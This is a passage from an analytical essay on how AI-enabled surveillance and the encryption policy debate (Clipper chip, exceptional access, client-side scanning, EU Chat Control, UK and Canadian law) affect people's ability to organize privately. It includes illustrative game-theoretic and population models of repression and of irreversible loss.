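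But a government that already knows what it wants doesn't need trial and error. In the model, it can silence any population, however bold, by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything, and threatening a punishment so severe that nobody risks it. If people believe the threat, the government never has to carry it out. Boldness therefore protects people only while surveillance is incomplete, threats are not fully believable, or punishing a crowd takes too many resources. Automated penalties could weaken that protection. When officials in Henan turned bank depositors' health codes red to keep them from travelling, punishing a thousand people can't have taken much more work than punishing one.

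The people in this model also ignore one another, so nobody gains courage from seeing a neighbour speak. The model therefore omits the cascades through which small protests become large ones. But in preliminary simulations that let people influence each other's attitudes, a small group of bold dissidents still could not set off wider defiance. The model is better at explaining why individuals speak or keep quiet than at predicting revolts.

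### When technology helps both sides

The drivers could find one another using the same phones that let police follow them. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled a contest in which better technology makes it easier for the opposition to organize and for the government to carry out preventive repression.

In the worked example, the government chooses *r*, the probability of stopping an opposition group before it mobilizes. The opposition chooses *p*, the probability of bringing down the government if it does mobilize. The government therefore falls with probability *p* × (1 − *r*). Effort reduces the government's payoff by *r*²/2*t* and the opposition's by *p*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology, so a higher *t* makes the same effort less burdensome for both.

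Each side does as well as it can given what the other is doing. For the government this means *r* = *t* × *p*, so it represses more when the opposition is more dangerous. For the opposition it means *p* = *t* × (1 − *r*), so it tries less hard when it expects the police to stop it anyway. Solving the two equations together gives:

*r* = *t*² / (1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t* / (1 + *t*²)

| Level of technology (*t*) | Chance that the government stops the group early | Chance that a group that mobilizes wins | Overall chance that the government falls |
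|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

In the model, better technology at first endangers the government because the opposition gains more from it. Above a technology level of about 0.58, the government gains more, and from 1 upwards the opposition also starts to give up. Early optimism about the internet and later pessimism could therefore both have been right for their time. But the levels don't correspond to any real technology, so the model can't be used to tell whether a particular country has passed the turning point.

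More generally, preventive repression rises with technology in every version of Dragu and Lupu's model, even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater danger. If the technology helps only the government, as they think facial recognition may, the government's chance of falling goes down from the start. But they treat the opposition as a single player, so their model ignores free riding and the problem of finding out who else is willing to act. If technology does more to solve those problems than to help the police, the turning point would come later.

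### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's 2025 uprising shows how fast people can organize in the open. In early September the government banned 26 online platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and the group-chat service Discord (Kharel, *Lessons from Nepal on the High Cost of Controlling Online Expression*, 2025). It did not shut down the whole internet. According to The Star's *From Discord to Bitchat, tech at the heart of Nepal protests* (2025), many people rushed to virtual private networks, which can get around such blocks by routing traffic through computers elsewhere.

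Someone using the name "Pseudonym" posted the first message on a Discord server called Youths Against Corruption on the evening of 7 September, according to Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State*. Protesters filled the streets of Kathmandu the next day, and at least 19 of them died in a police crackdown. The government restored the apps, but the killings had made people angrier. On 9 September crowds set fire to parliament, Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned and the army took charge of the streets. At least 51 people had died by 12 September.

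Organizers used Discord to arrange meeting points and medical help. ICT Frame's *Discord Became Nepal's Protest Communication Headquarters* reports that protesters also used its live voice channels to follow police movements and share escape routes. After Oli resigned, members of a server with more than 145,000 people debated who should lead the country. Many favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who then became interim prime minister. Representatives of the group that ran the server joined talks on choosing her cabinet, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

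A chat with 145,000 members is not private, and any police officer with an account could probably have joined it. It is unclear how much the police read, or whether they could match the invented names to real people. They had less than two days to try between the first message and Oli's resignation. The ban also helped the organizers, because everybody who lost their apps knew that millions of others had lost theirs on the same day. The government itself had made the grievance common knowledge. People were already angry about corruption, but few foresaw the result. Shaswot Lamichhane, an 18-year-old early participant, told Open's *Dissent is Digital* (2025) that "even we didn't realise things would take this turn".

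Nepal is a weak test of AI monitoring because it was a fragile democracy, not a surveillance state. Kazakhstan and Iran are better tests. Kazakhstan makes people register their SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 it briefly made them install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Karpa notes that mass protests still broke out there in January 2022. In Iran, cameras failed to prevent the uprising of January 2026. Both governments still needed soldiers to survive, and the force they used killed hundreds of people in Kazakhstan and far more in Iran.

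### What uprisings and quiet can prove

Such uprisings can mislead people about whether monitoring works, because the uprisings that people hear about are those that the police failed to stop early. In Dragu and Lupu's example, a group that manages to mobilize has a 24% chance of winning whether the technology level is 0.25 or 4, but the government's overall chance of falling is 22% at the lower level and 1% at the higher. A researcher who studied only groups that mobilized would think that technology had changed nothing.

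A period without uprisings is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of an uprising each year without monitoring, and monitoring would halve that. Its chance of going ten years without an uprising would be 60% without monitoring and 78% with it, so ten quiet years would be only weak evidence that monitoring works. A single uprising would also prove little, since even with monitoring the chance of at least one in ten years would be 22%.

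People may also stay at home because they are content, services have improved, or they expect soldiers to shoot. East Germany's decades of quiet ended within weeks in 1989. Where surveillance does keep people quiet, much of the effect may come from arrests, as Xu found in Chinese counties. The police in Delhi also relied on mass detentions, so a smaller crowd there would be weak evidence for the effect of their digital tools alone.

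Better evidence must include groups that never got as far as protesting. Sullivan could study such groups in Guatemala because the police files became public after the civil war. Comparable records from an AI surveillance system would show how many groups the software found, how many it missed, and what the police did next.

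## Encryption and the dispute over access to messages

Police can use a language model to monitor plans for a strike only if they can obtain the text. End-to-end encryption often prevents this by letting only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company carrying it. Governments have looked for ways around it since the early 1990s, and most cryptographers have opposed these efforts.

### How two phones keep a secret

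Suppose that Ana and Marek, two of the bus drivers, want to discuss a strike. Ana's phone picks a secret number, 6, and Marek's picks 15. Each phone raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder to the other phone:

5⁶ mod 23 = 8 and 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

Ana's phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, Marek's raises 8 to the power of 15, and both get the same remainder:

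19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

The phones can now use 2 as the key to their messages, although neither phone sent it. Someone who copied everything they sent each other would have 5, 23, 8 and 19, but would still need to work out one of the secret numbers. That takes seconds with numbers this small. Real apps use a related calculation with enormous numbers, designed to make working out the secret numbers impractical.

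The weak point is the company's server, which passes the public numbers along. Whoever controls it could give Ana and Marek substitute numbers, then read every message before forwarding it. Signal and WhatsApp let users compare a code in person to rule this out, but most people never do.

Some popular apps protect messages less than their users assume. Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only in one-to-one "secret chats," which users have to turn on, so the company holds the keys to ordinary group chats.

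### What encryption leaves exposed

A company that can't read Ana's messages still has to deliver them, so it handles their metadata. Companies vary a lot in how much of this metadata they keep. An FBI document from January 2021, which the campaign group Property of the People obtained, lists what each app could give investigators. WhatsApp could report the source and destination of a target's messages every 15 minutes. Signal could supply only the date someone registered and the date they last connected.

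Encryption also doesn't protect messages once they are decrypted on a phone. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read whatever its owner can, and spyware can copy messages as they appear. An app may encrypt a chat end to end but save a backup to an online account that the storage company can open. Anyone in a group chat can also show it to the police. Delhi's intelligence units could follow public and semi-private WhatsApp groups by joining them, without having to break the app's encryption.

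AI assistants that read the screen add a newer risk, because they can read messages after the phone or computer has decrypted them. Microsoft's Recall, released in 2025 for some Windows computers, takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for what they saw earlier. The screenshots stay on the computer, where someone who seized or hacked it could look for them. Signal's developers responded by blocking screenshots of their Windows app by default. Other assistants send what they capture to a company's servers, which creates a copy outside the encrypted chat. Even if Ana avoids these assistants, she can't tell whether Marek uses one.

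The protection therefore differs from one part of organizing a strike to the next:

| Task | What encryption hides | What can still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Finding members | What the organizer says to each person | Metadata, or a colleague who reports the approach |
| Agreeing on demands and a plan | The whole discussion | One seized or hacked phone, an informer, a screen-reading assistant |
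| Collecting money | Messages about donations | Bank and payment records |
| Calling out the crowd | Very little | The call itself, which has to reach strangers |

Encryption is most useful to small groups of people who already trust one another and are working out a plan. It also helps people who have never attracted police attention, because the police can't read everyone's messages at once and have to target phones or groups one at a time.

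### Spare keys

The first big public fight was over the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in April 1993 for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could identify the chip, collect the two halves and decrypt the conversation.

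In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (1994) showed how users could stop the police from decrypting their calls. The receiving chip checked the block of data meant to give police access, but its checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average, after which the call would work normally. The flaw was fixable, but few customers wanted a telephone whose key the government held, and free encryption software was already spreading. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

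The idea returned as exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted messages. After Apple and Google strengthened the encryption on their phones in 2014, the FBI pressed for such access without specifying a design. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), a group of 15 computer security specialists, pointed out that good messaging systems delete each key soon after use so that a later thief cannot read old messages, whereas exceptional access requires someone to keep a means of reading them. It would also make systems more complicated, which creates new flaws, and whoever held the keys would be an attractive target for hackers. The group also asked which governments would get access, since a company that complied with US demands would find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

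Hacks of telephone networks have since strongly supported this argument. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American telephone networks and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law had required carriers to make such wiretaps possible. That December the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. In 2004 and 2005, intruders had used the wiretapping function of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

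### A silent participant

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could quietly add a police officer to a chat, which would require no spare keys. The server already sends each phone a list of the group's members, so it could send the officer's public key along with everyone else's and stop the app from announcing a new member. The messages would stay encrypted, but the officer could read them too. Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Levy and Robinson also argued that details of any such scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch services.

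In 2019 a coalition of 47 companies, campaign groups and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, rejected the idea in an open letter to GCHQ. Their main objection was that companies would have to mislead users about who was in a conversation. If companies could do this to one suspect, no user could be sure it wasn't happening to them. For the bus drivers, this would mean the authorities could read their messages without an informer having to win their trust.

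Britain did not put the proposal into law, but other governments have tried it. In March 2025 France's National Assembly voted down a clause in a drug-trafficking bill that would have forced companies to provide this kind of access. Such access has become harder to provide secretly since 2023, when WhatsApp and Apple introduced systems that help phones detect false keys sent by a server.

### Scanning on the phone

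Client-side scanning avoids the encryption by checking messages or photos on the user's device before the app encrypts them. Apple announced a version in August 2021. An iPhone would calculate a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. Apple could examine the matches only after an account had about 30 of them.

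The threshold does a lot to prevent accidents. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, and ten million people each store 10,000 photos. About 100,000 people would have at least one false match and about 500 would have at least two, but almost certainly nobody would have 30.

A threshold doesn't protect users if someone changes what the software looks for. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), written by many of the same specialists as *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that scanning everyone's device is bulk surveillance, even if nearly all the results stay on the phone. Users can't check which files the hashes represent, so a government could add the hash of a strike leaflet and find every phone that held a copy. Criminals could alter their images slightly to avoid a match, or send innocent people images designed to trigger one. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outside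 researchers had extracted its hashing software from iPhones and made two different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

### The law in late 2026

Client-side scanning remained a possibility in European law. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order companies to search messages, including encrypted ones. The permanent rules, nicknamed "Chat Control", were still under negotiation in early December 2026.

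Temporary EU rules already let companies scan unencrypted messages if they choose. Earlier rules lapsed on 3 April 2026 because legislators could not agree on an extension, and the EU replaced them in July with rules that run until April 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning, which examines a message before encryption. This exclusion exempts WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) confirms.

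Until recently, the permanent law looked likely to include the same protection. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. But according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chaired the talks for the member states, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the section on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

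Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament insists on limiting searches to specific users and requiring a judge's permission, while the Commission and most governments want broader powers. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, said that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, as O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

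Britain has relied on secret orders to individual companies. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to help investigators. According to Martin, the notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to an iCloud account only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, but people elsewhere could still turn it on in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple's claim is joined with another brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals, according to the Courts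 and Tribunals Judiciary's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026).

The strongest foreign opposition to the order came from the United States. President Donald Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and his director of national intelligence expressed "grave concern". However, some American legislators have wanted similar powers. A 2025 Florida bill would have made social media companies decrypt children's messages for police, but it did not pass.

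Canada is close to adopting Bill C-22, which would create new powers for lawful access to data. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026 and returned it to the House of Commons with modest amendments. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that senators first rejected, by 49 votes to 13, an amendment that would have stopped the government from making companies decrypt information or weaken encryption under one part of the bill. He notes that the bill's supporters called the amendment both unnecessary and harmful to lawful access. These objections are hard to reconcile, because an amendment that changed nothing could not hinder the police.

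The Canadian government maintains that Bill C-22 requires no backdoors and lets companies refuse any demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability", according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) argue in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* that this safeguard is too limited. Its reach depends largely on what counts as "systemic". Adding a silent participant to one chat might not count, even though the company would need software that could add one to any chat.

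Some laws target organizers without requiring anyone to read a message. India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a particular message if a court or competent authority orders it. Such orders are limited to serious offences, but these include offences against public order. The rule would help the police find the few people willing to act first. China's counter-terrorism law goes further and requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data.

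### The case for access

Supporters of access see encryption as a new obstacle to the long-accepted power to search. After the tribunal's ruling, a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this view, elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide what the police may search.

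Child protection is the most powerful example. Companies find most known abuse images by scanning for them, which they can't do on their servers if they can't read the messages. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such abuse, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from grouping related reports, but the centre has also warned that encryption leaves abuse undetected. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. Children in abuse images also have a privacy interest, since strangers may share the pictures for years.

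Organized criminals value private channels too. French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, in 2020. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to the EU police agency Europol, and investigators had collected about 115 million conversations. People planning political violence have also used encrypted messaging. Members of the Oath Keepers, an American militia, used Signal to prepare for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the men who plotted to kidnap Michigan's governor in 2020 used encrypted chats.

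These cases raise a problem for anyone who defends encryption as a check on rulers. Encryption works best for small groups whose members trust one another, and a terrorist cell fits that description at least as well as the founders of a mass movement do. Unlike a movement, which eventually has to go public, a cell can stay hidden until it attacks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the most far-reaching case for monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon in a kitchen, some people would, because a large enough population always includes a few who want mass destruction. If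 one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that is 800 people in a world of 8 billion, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom concludes that a civilization in this position might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He recognizes that even building such a system creates a risk of totalitarianism, and as a partial remedy he suggests designing it so that several independent parties must approve any access to the data.

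### How the critics reply

The security objection is the best supported, since hackers have used wiretapping systems built for the police. It is strongest against stored keys and weaker against adding a silent participant, which needs no central store of keys. But a hacker who took control of the function for adding silent participants could use it too.

Critics also point out that the police have other ways to get messages. In the Michigan case, the FBI had an informant in the group who could read its encrypted chats. Prosecutors convicted the leader of the Oath Keepers partly on Signal messages from members' phones. In 2016 the FBI stopped trying to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone after an outside company found a way in. But informants are scarce, and hacking depends on security flaws that police have a reason to keep secret, which leaves everyone else's phone at risk. Hacking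 can also reach beyond existing suspects, as it did when police broke into EncroChat and collected messages from users across the network.

The fear of scope creep is well founded. Technology companies first used hash matching widely against child abuse images, and in 2016 several of them began sharing hashes of terrorist propaganda. In 2023 the news site Balkan Insight published minutes in which Europol officials told the European Commission that the proposed scanning would also be useful against other kinds of crime. Neither example involved political opponents. They show how easily a scanning system's purpose can grow, but whether it ends in repression depends on who controls the list of material it searches for.

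Access to messages would do little about the danger Bostrom describes, in which someone builds a weapon alone in a kitchen. That person has no accomplice to write to, so police would have to watch the kitchen itself. Where they worked, controls on dangerous materials and equipment would restrict people's freedom much less than that surveillance. If a weapon needed only ordinary materials, Bostrom's argument would be much harder to answer, and the world would have to choose between two catastrophic risks.

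### Privacy for groups

Both sides usually argue about security, crime and the individual's right to privacy. The British government's comparison mentions a home, a parcel and a car, but not a meeting. The EU's temporary rules discuss privacy, data protection and confidential conversations with lawyers, doctors and journalists, but the reasons in their preamble do not mention freedom of assembly or association.

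This omission matters because groups lose their privacy faster than individuals do. If the authorities could read the messages of one person in ten, chosen at random, 90% of people would keep their privacy. But a group of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one person whose messages were exposed (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and a group of 30 would have a 96% chance. A judge who weighed only the harm to each individual would miss most of this effect.

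The US Supreme Court recognized the privacy of groups long before encrypted apps existed. In 1956 Alabama demanded that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, hand over the names and addresses of its members in the state. The group refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group. Members whose names had become known had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosing the list would have discouraged people from joining. The court held that privacy in a group may be "indispensable to preservation of freedom of association".

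That protection has limits. The 1958 ruling distinguished an earlier case in which the court had let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists because of the Klan's violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. The 1958 and 2021 rulings both concern governments that ask an organization for its list, but a government that can reconstruct the list from metadata doesn't have to ask. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the court refused by five votes to four to consider a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian politics, because the plaintiffs complained only of its chilling effect.

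International bodies have connected encryption to association, but mostly in passing. David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, wrote in his 2015 report on encryption and anonymity that the two give individuals and groups a zone of privacy for forming and sharing opinions. He thought courts should order decryption only case by case and for specific targets. He based his argument on freedom of opinion and expression, and listed peaceful assembly and association among other rights that may depend on secure communication. His UN colleague Clément Voule gave association more attention in a 2019 report on assembly and association in the digital age, which urged governments to protect strong encryption.

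The leading European case is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017, Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its secret chats without weakening encryption for everyone. A Russian Telegram user who was not a suspect took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which agreed that the demand was disproportionate because it would affect all users. The court also found that weakening encryption in this way could make general surveillance possible. Russia had left the court's system by then, but the ruling still matters for Britain and every EU country. The court based its decision on the right to private life and did not rule on freedom of association.

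The security objection would disappear if engineers found a way to give access only to the police. A stronger argument from association would still apply, because a ruler could use even a perfectly secure system to find the people planning a strike. Defenders of organizing therefore have a reason to oppose some forms of access even when the technology works as intended. They also have to explain, as the court did with the Klan, when a group's violence justifies looking inside it.

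### When AI does the reading

Much of the debate took place when people had to read whatever the police obtained. By the estimate used earlier, reading the messages of ten million people would take 50,000 officers. If each of their 400 million daily messages comes to 30 tokens (small pieces of text), and a language model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the model could read them all for about $1,200 a day. Exceptional access meant for a few thousand warrants could then be used to search the whole country's messages without extra staff, and only the law would prevent it.

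AI also makes it easier to widen a search. A scanner that compares hashes can find only copies of images on its list, but a language model on the same phone could follow a new instruction to look for people discussing a strike. The EU's temporary rules try to prevent something like this by allowing software to scan text only if it can detect nothing but patterns that suggest abuse and cannot work out what a conversation is about. A language model seems unlikely to meet that condition, since it detects such patterns from the meaning of the text.

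A model that searched messages for bomb-making plans and reported nothing else would reveal less about innocent people than an officer reading those messages. Bostrom's idea of requiring several independent parties to agree could apply to the model's instructions as well as its findings. This would protect people only as long as those parties could refuse the government, and a ruler who already controlled the courts and regulators could change the instructions anyway.

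The European Parliament's demand that a judge approve each target therefore matters more than it did when reading messages was slow. Judges can consider only so many cases carefully, which would still limit how many people's messages the police could read. But AI could write thousands of convincing applications a day, so the limit would hold only if judges were willing to reject most of them or leave them waiting.

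## When the loss could become irreversible

If neither encryption nor the courts protect private conversation, people may still win it back later. This is easiest when private coordination is merely suppressed, meaning that the police stop groups from forming but people would form them again soon after the police eased off. East Germans founded several opposition groups within weeks in the autumn of 1989. Private coordination is harder to restore if the old groups, the meeting places and the trust between strangers have gone too, because people need years to rebuild them. The loss becomes irreversible only when nobody who wants private coordination back can restore it, a point called the irreversibility threshold.

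A loss can be irreversible even if it is physically possible to undo, because a ruler might be able to switch off the monitoring but never do it. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses such cases in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks the usual term, "lock-in", wrongly suggests a state that nobody could leave, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society but keep choosing not to. By "persistent path-dependence" he means an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and changes how good we should expect that future to be.

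Most surveillance states would not make the loss irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, from which societies can generally recover. It reserves "existential" for outcomes such as a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. For the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, even a regime that ends after centuries is an existential catastrophe if it has ruined humanity's prospects. If those prospects are still open afterwards, he considers it only a "dark age".

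### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether this was inevitable or just luck. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous when new leaders took over from Stalin and Mao. A hidden opposition did not overthrow the regime in any of these cases.

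Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can control who its next leaders are. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime's future leaders have to learn from them or the country falls dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. His two greatest fears are therefore technology that helps regimes control succession and a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

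Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, which discusses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, doubts that ordinary citizens' contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and attributes the ban on such contact to the leaders' paranoia. East Germany fits this view poorly, since West German television and the exodus through Hungary helped bring protesters onto the streets of Leipzig.

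Caplan also argues, in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution. Mises had claimed that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown. If Caplan is right, citizens who could no longer coordinate privately would lose a weaker protection than the argument about surveillance assumes.

But successors also need to coordinate privately, so monitoring could block change by new leaders as well as popular revolt. Before Nikita Khrushchev could dismantle Stalin's system, he had to conspire with colleagues to arrest Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. If Beria had been able to monitor the leadership as closely as AI might allow, the plot could have failed.

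In a 2009 Econlib post, Caplan argued that the Soviet Union did not have to fall. He wrote that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, communism "could have lasted forever", and he attributed its collapse to Mikhail Gorbachev's botched reforms. This claim can't be tested. A stagnant economy would have given any Soviet leader some reason to attempt reform, although North Korea has survived far worse poverty with strict internal security and nuclear weapons of its own.

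### Putting a number on it

In his 80,000 Hours analysis of stable totalitarianism, Stephen Clare estimates the risk over the next century at 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The last figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If monitoring weakened that resistance enough to raise the 5% to 25%, the overall risk would be about 1.6%.

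Caplan's estimate covers a much longer period. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. He also estimated how the chance would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
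| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries changes the estimate by a factor of 250, but this is partly a matter of definition, since a world government can hardly exist alongside 200 independent states. Caplan's figures would not count a regime that entrenched itself in just one country for a thousand years, though Clare's analysis does allow for one. A government could buy, copy or steal the technology and control its own population without conquering anyone.

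Both men acknowledge that their estimates rest on little evidence. The estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and both depend heavily on whether outsiders can still resist.

### A model of collapse and regrowth

A simple model shows how private coordination could be much harder to restore than to destroy. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. The share of society that is organized, *x*, changes at this rate:

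*growth* = *x* × [*b* × (1 − *x*) − *m* / (1 + *h* × *x*)]

- *x* runs from 0, where nobody belongs to a group that can plan out of the ruler's sight, to 1, where everybody does.
- *b* is the speed at which organized people recruit others. The factor (1 − *x*) slows recruitment as fewer people are left to recruit.
- *m* is monitoring pressure, the rate at which the police put isolated organizers out of action.
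- *h* is how far organized groups shield one another, for example by passing on warnings, lending rooms or hiding people. The more groups there are, the less damage the same monitoring does.

Suppose *b* is 1, *h* is 4 and time runs in years. When almost nobody is organized, organizers have almost no one to shield them, so growth depends only on whether *b* is greater than *m*. If *m* is 0.5, an organizer lasts two years on average and recruits two people in that time, so organization spreads. If *m* is 1.5, an organizer lasts about eight months on average and recruits fewer than one replacement, so organization dies out. It can regrow from almost nothing only if *m* is below 1.

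A society that is already organized can withstand more monitoring. When half the population belongs to groups, shielding divides the effect of monitoring by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Monitoring pressure of 1.5 then removes organized people at a rate of 0.5, and recruitment replaces them at the same rate. Half the population therefore stays organized under the same pressure that wipes out isolated organizers.

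Recruitment and losses balance whenever *m* = (1 − *x*) × (1 + 4*x*). The right-hand side equals 1 when nobody is organized, and it is largest, at about 1.56, when 37.5% of people are. Above 1.56 no level of organization can hold out. The table compares a strong civil society, in which 60% of people start out organized, with one that repression has reduced to 1%:

| Monitoring pressure (*m*) | Where the strong society settles | Where the nearly destroyed society settles |
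|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% organized | 89% organized |
| 0.9 | 78% | 78% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

At pressures between 1 and 1.56, the outcome depends on the past. If a government raises the pressure from 1.5 to 1.6, waits for every group to collapse and then returns to 1.5, no groups grow back. None would grow back at 1.2 either. An increase of 7% destroyed the groups, but the government would have to cut the pressure by more than a third, to below 1, before they could return.

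A short crackdown can do the same damage. At a pressure of 1.5, mass arrests that reduced the organized share from 50% to below 25% would start a collapse that continued after the arrests stopped.

Even when regrowth is possible, it can be slow. At a pressure of 0.9, organization would take about 35 years to grow from 0.1% of the population to 10%, compared with about nine years at 0.5. Distrust like that which outlasted the Stasi would slow recruitment further, so monitoring would have to fall even lower before groups could regrow.

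The gap between collapse and recovery exists only because groups protect one another. If *h* were 1 or less, organization would shrink gradually as monitoring increased and regrow when monitoring eased. But weak shielding would make a strong society more fragile, because any pressure above 1 would destroy it. AI could weaken shielding by tracing contacts, since the police could then find a group through the one sheltering it. A government might therefore cause a collapse without arresting isolated organizers any faster.

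The model leaves out chance events and cascades, which may be the most likely way out of the trap. At a pressure of 1.2, a sudden shock that drew 8% of the population into groups would let organization recover without any cut in monitoring. At 1.5, the shock would have to draw in more than 25%. The crowds in Leipzig grew within weeks, much faster than one-by-one recruitment would allow. Heavy monitoring therefore makes recovery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

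### From costly to irreversible

In the model, people can recover private coordination if somebody lowers the monitoring pressure. Officials might decide to lower it, the people who enforce it might refuse to continue, a new ruler might relax it, or a freer country might force or tempt the government to change. The loss becomes irreversible when none of these routes still works.

Officials can't push for less monitoring if they are monitored themselves. A minister who thinks the system has gone too far has to find out whether colleagues agree, and asking them is as risky as it is for a bus driver to ask coworkers about a strike. Refusal by enforcers matters less if enforcement needs only a few technicians, whom the ruler can pay well and watch closely. Automation might also leave citizens with nothing to bargain with, even if they managed to organize.

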